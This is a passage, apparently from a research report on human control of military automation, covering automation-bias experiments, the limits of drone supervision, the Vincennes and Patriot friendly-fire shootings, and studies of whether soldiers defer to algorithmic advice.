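Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent twenty years studying operators in realistic simulators of complex industrial plants, do not accept such general conclusions. They found that human-factors models had little success in predicting how people performed there. Their objection is serious because many of the classic experiments used students who had known a simplified task for an hour or two. A trained crew with its own procedures may cope much better, or fail for different reasons. Designers can use the experiments to learn what to look for, but not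 to predict how often a particular crew will miss an unlawful target.

Operators are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's measured awareness and their own ratings of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent said they had become more complacent. An operator who does not realise they have lost track of the situation will not ask for more time or refuse to approve an attack. For the same reason, a commander learns little by asking the crew whether they feel in control.

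### Following the machine when it is wrong

Automation bias arises while a machine still appears to work, whereas people in the experiments above struggled after the machine stopped working. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

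| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only their instruments. The students with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed them all.

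Yet the aided students gave more correct responses overall. An army that counted only that total would buy the aid and be right that it improved performance. The improvement came from the events the aid handled correctly. On the twelve events where the students were supposed to correct the aid, they often did not. In targeting, such cases are the reason for having a human reviewer.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Too much faith in the aid therefore does not fully explain their reliance. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors, which resembles "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group.

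Adding a second person may not help if people make less effort because they share the work with a machine. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who worked alone or in crews of two. Crews missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as individuals did. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so a second reviewer with no other task might have been more useful. Armed forces that require two signatures for a strike still should not assume that the second signature halves the risk.

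Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulation in which airline pilots received a false engine fire warning. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

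It matters whether the pilots ignored the other signs or never looked at them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a recent ethics article, distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people fail to consult contrary evidence that is easily available, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The weak form is close to negligence. Designers might reduce it by putting the contrary evidence where the operator will see it, but that would not help an operator who has already seen the evidence and still defers to the machine.

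Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it implies that operators have become lazy or gullible. When an alerting system fails to flag an event, people can miss it for several reasons, and the usual response of more training or stricter procedures does not address them all. For example, an operator may sensibly search the flagged areas first and run out of time before reaching the rest, and telling that operator to be less trusting would not help.

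The newest evidence comes mainly from civilian work with AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that people rely more on a system when its output is difficult to check, and that effort spent checking it makes them less complacent. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often failed to improve decisions, and very technical or very simple ones could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who knew little about AI. These studies covered fields such as medicine and law, where the expert usually has a patient or a case file to examine. Experiments on soldiers have given mixed results, but they are a better guide to whether soldiers would defer to a targeting system.

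### Approving an attack with only the machine's information

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the way a person deals with a task into four stages, each of which engineers can automate to a different degree. This scheme makes it easier to see where operators depend on machines. The table applies it to a drone that hunts rocket launchers.

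| Stage | What the machine does | What a person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Searches an area and records only moving vehicles | Look at the unfiltered video |
| Analysis | Labels one vehicle a rocket launcher, with a confidence of 0.94 | Compare the label with the image and other intelligence |
| Decision | Recommends a strike on that vehicle | Reject it or choose another option |
| Action | Flies to the vehicle and dives | Call off the attack before impact |

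Rules for weapons usually put a person at the third stage, to accept or reject the recommendation. If the machine has already done the first two stages, that person decides using facts the machine selected and interpreted.

Suppose the vehicle is a lorry carrying long pipes to a water project. The drone has discarded an hour of footage that showed workers loading the pipes, because nothing moved fast enough to trigger its filter. The software labels the lorry a launcher and shows the operator a cropped image of a vehicle with tubes on top, the label and a high confidence score. These agree because they all come from the same system. The operator is paying close attention, has a full minute to think and is free to refuse, but nothing on the screen gives a reason to.

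This operator may not have automation bias, since that would involve ignoring or failing to consult available evidence, and the operator has none. To correct the mistake, the operator would need a source that does not depend on the drone's software, such as the unfiltered video, a second sensor or a colleague who knows about the water project.

An AI system's recommendation can affect how people interpret other evidence. Endsley describes how people anchor on the system's suggestion by starting from it and then gathering information to agree or disagree with it, which tends to favour information that confirms it. For example, an analyst who starts by asking whether a vehicle is a launcher looks for tubes and finds them, but might have thought of a pipe lorry if the first question had been what the vehicle was.

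Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were more willing to automate sensing and analysis than risky decisions, if the automation was reliable. That is reasonable when the operator can check the analysis. In targeting, however, the identification of an object often determines whether it is attacked. Once everyone agrees that a lorry is a launcher and that no civilians are near it, the decision to attack may be almost automatic.

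One experiment suggests that keeping a person at the end of the process still has some value. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while pilots kept control of weapon release. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving the final release to pilots. The faster responses suggest that these pilots remained more engaged, but do not show that they could tell when the computer had identified the wrong target.

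### Why a more reliable system can make its errors harder to catch

Building a more reliable system reduces errors, but it also gives operators less reason to look for those that remain and less practice at finding them.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor an automatic system while doing other tasks. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while the system watched the engines and sometimes failed to report a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low for the other. The group with constant reliability caught only about 33 per cent of the system's failures, compared with about 82 per cent for the other group. When participants had only the engines to watch, they detected the failures very well in both conditions. People evidently moved their attention to other tasks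 once the system had behaved predictably for a while.

This was a rational use of attention, because someone with three jobs should spend the least time on the one that seems to need the least supervision. Romeo and Conti likewise report that people may trust a more accurate system more and be less likely to examine its output critically. Endsley calls this pattern the automation conundrum: the more functions engineers automate, and the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know to take over.

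A reviewer's reduced vigilance can matter even if the better machine is safer on average. Suppose an older program makes 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000. Its reviewer sees errors regularly and catches 40, so ten wrong attacks go ahead. A new program makes only five errors in 1,000, but its reviewer has come to expect none and catches just one, so four wrong attacks go ahead. The army is right to prefer the new program, although its reviewer now prevents one wrong attack instead of 40.

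Then the enemy changes its camouflage, and the new program's error rate rises to 50 in 1,000. If the reviewer still catches only one error in five, 40 wrong attacks go ahead, four times as many as with the old program. Automation improves results in routine situations but can make them much worse in unusual ones. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. It is a particular concern in war, because an enemy is always trying to create unusual situations.

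A good system can also hide the early signs of its own failure. Kaber and Endsley recount how the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for an engine that was gradually losing power. The crew noticed nothing wrong until the autopilot could no longer cope, and the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automatic systems can hide problems in this way, and wanted them to fail obviously. A target-recognition program often gives no such warning, because it returns a label and a number in the same format whether it has recognised a tank or mistaken a tractor for one.

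Machine learning makes it even harder to know when to be suspicious. Endsley points out that users learn what to expect of an AI system through experience, and that the system may then change when its developers retrain it. A crew that has learned to distrust a program in fog may still distrust it there after an update has fixed that fault and introduced another in snow.

Operators find it hard to calibrate their trust in a very good system. Relying heavily on a program that is right 99 times in 100 is sensible on average. But to catch the one error, the operator must know how that case differs from the others, and a highly reliable system produces few errors to learn from. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

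### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Armed forces want one person to supervise many drones, partly because trained operators are scarce. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a formula for "fan-out", the number of vehicles that one operator can handle:

FO = NT/IT + 1

An operator can handle NT/IT + 1 vehicles. NT is neglect time, how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops too far. IT is interaction time, how long the operator needs to deal with it. While the first vehicle runs unattended, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, and the 1 counts the first vehicle. If a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones.

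This assumes that the operator is always ready the moment a drone needs help. But the drone may have to wait while the operator finishes with another one, works out what this one has been doing, or fails to notice that it needs help. If waiting adds 15 seconds to each interaction, the calculation becomes 60/30 + 1 = 3, so the operator can handle three drones instead of five, although neither the aircraft nor the operator's skill at the controls has changed.

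In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Paul Mitchell measured these delays in simulations of multiple drones. Allowing for the delays lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent. The largest source of delay was lost situation awareness, where drones waited because the operator had not realised that they needed attention. Even when the automation acted unless the operator stepped in, the prediction fell by 36 per cent.

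In an earlier experiment on missiles, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel rather than students. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Performance also tended to deteriorate once people were busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. A unit that plans to keep its operators fully occupied therefore leaves no margin for an unexpected event.

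Neither 12 missiles nor five drones is a general limit. The fan-out formula works best for similar vehicles that operate independently and need help at fairly regular intervals. In combat, several drones may reach their targets at once, and an operator who could handle the average workload may be overwhelmed for two critical minutes.

The formula also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone might keep a safe course for ten minutes without attention, but a street that was empty when the operator last looked can fill with people within a minute. The drone's neglect time is therefore ten minutes for navigation, but perhaps less than one minute for deciding whether an attack is still lawful. A manufacturer that uses the navigation figure can truthfully advertise a large fan-out, even though an operator controlling that many drones could not properly supervise their attacks.

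Better automation increases neglect time, the time a drone can operate without attention, so one operator can handle more drones. But the longer a drone is neglected, the less the operator knows about it when it needs attention. Some of the gain is then lost, because the operator either takes longer to deal with the drone or accepts its proposal without catching up.

A decision aid can also add to a busy operator's workload. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Willems and Heiney had sixteen professional air traffic controllers handle light and heavy simulated traffic with different amounts of automation. More automation increased their workload and reduced their situation awareness, although expert observers tended to rate their performance as better. The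 controllers trusted the tool less in heavy traffic, when its help would have been more useful. They were new to the tool, so some of the extra effort might have disappeared with experience.

Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, avoid part of the problem because the operator gives orders to the group. Julie Adams and colleagues studied this during field exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and reported the results in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent more than a hundred air and ground robots through a mock town by choosing from prepared tactics, such as surrounding a building. The commander's workload, estimated continuously from body sensors, often passed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

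The answer to the title's question is therefore a qualified yes, based on very few commanders who knew the system well. They supervised the swarm as a whole and did not have to judge a hundred separate attacks. The commander decided to have the robots surround a building and let the software work out which robot went where, as an officer leaves such details to soldiers.

Giving a swarm more attention can make it perform worse. In simulations from 2012, Phillip Walker and colleagues found that a swarm sometimes needs time to settle after an order, and that a new order given too early disrupts it. They called this "neglect benevolence". In fan-out models, performance declines the longer a robot is neglected, whereas a swarm's supervisor may have to wait through behaviour that looks wrong but will correct itself. That habit of waiting could be dangerous if the swarm is armed, because the operator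 would need to tell temporary disorder from the start of an attack on the wrong target.

Coordination also does little to shorten the time a person needs to examine a target. If a hundred drones each find a possible target within ten minutes, and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews will take 50 minutes. The operator can skip most of the targets, approve them in batches or spend six seconds on each. Only the first option leaves time to examine the targets the swarm attacks.

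## What do the Patriot and Vincennes shootings show?

Most of the evidence on how operators lose control comes from simulators, where following a wrong instruction harms nobody. American air-defence crews have made similar mistakes with live missiles. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Official investigations let us compare what the machines recorded with what the crews believed.

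### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles to track and attack many targets at once. In the summer of 1988 the ship was in the Persian Gulf, where US warships were escorting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the weekend of 4 July, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the military.

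The official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from the Vincennes. The ship moved towards the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the ship.

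The table compares the ship's data tapes with events in its combat information centre, the room where the captain directed the fighting. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require for any track from Iran |
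| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a code that Iranian F-14s use; another operator tags the track as an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superior commander that an F-14 is approaching; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire, although he had planned to shoot at this range |
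| 10:23 | 15 miles, over 11,000 feet | The tactical information coordinator begins to report a descent |
| 10:24:05 | Over 12,000 feet, about 380 knots, still climbing | The captain, told that the aircraft is diving and speeding up, turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board the airliner died. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible threat from the air for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and was directing a gun battle with boats throughout. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and equipment off the desks.

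The F-14 report probably began with a real signal that came from another aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer an electronic challenge with a code, and armed forces use them for "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The airliner answered only in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft share. The identification supervisor selected its track soon after take-off, but his separate IFF display stayed set to receive replies from where the airliner had been at that moment. An operator had to move this setting, the "range gate", by hand, and nobody did for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the display could have picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor saw a Mode II code associated with F-14s and attributed it to the airliner.

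The reported descent is harder to explain. The large shared screens could not show altitude, which appeared only in small readouts on individual consoles. The coordinator called out a descent whenever there was a gap on the voice circuit, although his own readout would have shown a steady climb. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the warning on without looking at the readout in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the investigators. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain's decision.

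Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have read out distances that his listeners took for altitudes. *The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, explains the error more simply as a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then adopted 4131, the number used by a nearby frigate, the USS Sides. The old number passed to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, somebody answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

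The 1988 report does not name this mix-up as a cause, but some of its details are consistent with it. It records that a Vincennes operator briefly called up track 4474 when that track was moving at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, a speed it never reached. If the later account is right, at least one person read the data correctly but for the wrong aircraft. In that case, preventing the system from reusing a track number during an engagement would have been more useful than asking the crew to pay closer attention to their screens.

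The captain of the Sides had meanwhile concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had. The Vincennes did have the better radar, but its crew had misidentified the aircraft.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes shooting as evidence that rejecting a machine's advice can be as harmful as following it blindly. The paper says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The Navy's report does not support that description.

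Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, speed and climb, and recorded the airliner's Mode III code and no Mode II code. These data were consistent with an airliner and contradicted the crew's two most alarming reports. They did not identify the aircraft, because the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. People, not the software, labeled the aircraft "assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that this was still "a matter for human judgment".

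The crew therefore had no recommendation to reject, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. They neglected good measurements and believed one another instead. They also relied on a machine at the crucial moment, since the false F-14 report came from an IFF display.

It is uncertain whether better use of the data would have saved the flight. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information. Crowe thought the crew would probably have done the same without the F-14 label, since the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and not answering. He also doubted that the report of a descent was decisive, but General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe's view suited the Pentagon's decision not to blame the crew, which the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian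 Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported. But the standing order supports his view, because it treated an unidentified aircraft from Iran as hostile until someone could show otherwise.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with it for more than 35 years, describes its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, which makes it a semi-autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

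Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, and its rules handled unusual situations poorly. The mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Early studies, including Hawley's, found the mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using it.

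The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley recalls that the Army came home "very full of itself" and complacent about the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He warned about this in 1992 but, by his own account, had no effect.

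The Army again used Patriot against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the batteries had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged the overall performance a "substantial success". Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

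That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose Patriot's software had recognised every Iraqi missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones, so a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time. There were more chances for error than the number of flights suggests, because several batteries could observe the same flight. The board estimated there could have been millions of such observations.

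### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's radar picked up the aircraft as it began to descend from about 18,000 feet. The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The system challenged the track electronically and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The missile killed both men in the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

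The radar had tracked a real object, but the software mislabelled it. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on those in use worldwide. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

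Several checks that might have caught the mistake were missing:

- **The Tornado's transponder** had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the engagement.
- **The battery's unencrypted codes** were not loaded. All coalition aircraft used this simpler mode, called Mode 1, as well as Mode 4.
- **The battery's communications equipment** was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and so lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
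- **The Tornado's route home** took no account of where the Patriot batteries were or where they could shoot.

The crew's training made these gaps more dangerous. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised against generic threats rather than learning to spot false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

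American and British officials emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and said the crew had followed existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy likewise analysed the shooting as a loss of control across a whole system. The British explanation is more convincing, because a transponder can fail on any flight and a safe system needs another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

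According to Hawley, commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but having crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. They apparently wanted a person to check each engagement first.

Early in April, radio interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired without further approval. Its missile destroyed an F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

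In this case it is hard to say who decided to fire. The director gave the order that led to the launch but did not intend an attack. The launcher crews obeyed an order to get ready. After the launch, people could only try to abort the missile. The standby procedure had put a person back into the process, but the step that the director understood as preparation caused the machine to fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the board, unlike the director, knew which evidence would turn out to matter. He also argued that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley's account is personal, and his own warnings had gone unheeded, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently support his central complaint about training.

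### What investigators found and what changed

The Defense Science Board identified three general weaknesses. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, new displays and different training.

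It also examined a third incident, in which an American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked the plane, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The pilot's side had taken the battery for an enemy one. Better training for Patriot crews could not solve the problem alone, because the pilot's side made mistakes too.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory about vigilance in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory asked Hawley to investigate. He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had failed to see that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating one by hand.

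The reforms that followed are easier to document than their effects. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing the recommendations of its inquiry and of the senior RAF commander who reviewed it. The inquiry had recommended closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander added that every aircraft's IFF should be checked after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should respond to every type of IFF failure. These measures help even if Patriot crews trust the system as much as before.

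The US Defense Science Board expected Patriot to gradually become a better-connected system by about 2015. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported in 2005 that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A test without friendly aircraft could measure how many missiles a crew stopped, but not whether the crew could avoid shooting down its own side. The Army tested a later version of the software with users in 2012 and 2013, according to DOT&E, but the fact that it ran these tests doesn't show that crews had become better at rejecting false tracks.

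After the Vincennes shooting, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested displaying "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty also wanted crews to train with targets that behaved like airliners near simulated enemies. These proposals addressed specific errors but would not have changed the standing order to assume that every aircraft from Iran was an enemy, which Crist promised to correct separately.

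*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents further back, to the way armed forces buy systems and develop their software. Both shootings support this, because earlier decisions by other people made the crews' mistakes easier to make. Patriot had an automatic mode largely because one was available from Safeguard, and the designers of the IFF display on the Vincennes had left a busy operator to move the range gate by hand.

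### When should a crew trust the machine?

A rule to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew accepted their system's wrong classification. It would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed to pay more attention to their system's measurements. The captain of the Sides trusted his own radar but deferred to the Vincennes because he assumed its crew had better radar information.

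No general attitude towards machines would have helped all three crews. A rule of trusting measurements but doubting labels would have worked on the Vincennes, where the altitude was right and the F-14 label wrong. It might also have helped with the Tornado, which was where the radar put it. It would have failed with the F/A-18, because interference had created the missile track itself. The crews needed to know how their particular equipment could go wrong, and to have some way of checking it during the engagement.

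All three crews would have benefited from information independent of the reports and sensors they were relying on, and such information sometimes existed. The Sides had an accurate picture of Flight 655, and someone with a wider view of the airspace might have recognised the Tornado. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the coordinator's mistaken report of a descent, which could have made it seem well confirmed, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that belief independently.

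Two of the crews also treated silence as stronger evidence than it was. The Vincennes repeatedly challenged Flight 655 by radio, and its captain took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostile intent. The briefing for US ships arriving in the Gulf had warned that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military distress frequency. The crew also used the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor it, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. If fighters and airliners are both likely to stay silent, a missing reply does little to distinguish them. The Tornado's missing IFF reply was similarly weak evidence, given how badly the encrypted system had performed in exercises.

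More time helps an operator only if it brings new evidence or a chance to check the old. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software was likely to correct itself. Rogers did wait, letting the airliner come from 20 miles to about ten before he fired, but the information he received in those minutes was worse.

### The days when nothing happened

Investigations of disasters cannot show how often crews make such mistakes, but the U.S. Department of Defense report includes rare data on ordinary days. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and two airliners. None of those challenges led to a disaster like Flight 655, but in one of them a British Airways flight obeyed a warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

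Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in which the system classified the target as a missile, and in two of them the target was a friendly aircraft. That proportion is alarming, but it comes from one short war and leaves out every occasion on which a crew saw a false missile track and correctly held fire. Without the number of those occasions, nobody can calculate what share of the system's errors the crews caught.

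The same gap makes it hard to be sure of the causes. Stress, short deadlines and trust in colleagues were present in these shootings, but surely also on many days when crews made the right decision. To find out which matters most, researchers would need to compare the failures with those successes or vary the conditions in an experiment.

The cases also cannot show whether a person or a machine should have made the final decision. A computer using only the Vincennes's recorded data might not have fired at Flight 655, or it might have applied the standing order and fired sooner. Patriot's automatic mode fired at the F/A-18 without a person intending it, but it also helped stop ballistic missiles that would have arrived before a crew could complete each step by hand.

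## Do soldiers defer to algorithms or distrust them?

Accident reports don't show how often crews follow a faulty machine. In an experiment, researchers can give hundreds of people the same wrong advice and count how many follow it. For decades they did this mostly with students and pilots. Since 2022 they have also run experiments on military decisions with members of the public, American cadets and Israeli military personnel.

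The cadets seldom followed a computer's wrong advice. The Israelis approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than from a program. Both results are evidence against the common view that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. They are weaker evidence about real targeting cells, where the same people review recommendations for weeks. The cadet study's prominent 44 per cent rate of "algorithm aversion" probably results from how the researchers counted.

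### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, run in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first completed five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten scored rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

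After each scored answer, a "team member" usually offered a second opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its identification was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In one of the nine conditions, they got no advice and their first answer stood.

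Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their "AI background", an index of how much they had heard about AI, knew about it and had used it. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little feel confident but do not yet know its limits.

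If that is right, an army that gives recruits a brief introduction to AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it. But the experiment compared people who already knew different amounts about AI instead of teaching anyone about it, and those people may have differed in other ways too. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

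A bigger difficulty is that the researchers counted every change of answer the same way, whether a participant corrected a mistake on good advice or gave up a right answer on bad advice. The curve therefore shows who tends to follow an AI's advice, but only indirectly who follows it too much. An extra analysis of participants who had done poorly during practice comes closer to measuring that. About half the changes that those with the least AI background made on an algorithm's advice were for the better, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

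Taking the AI's advice was often sensible because the task was hard. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely more than they would have by guessing. Operators who know the job well have less need of advice, whatever they think of machines. Participants who got no practice rounds right later changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

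### Cadets and civilians

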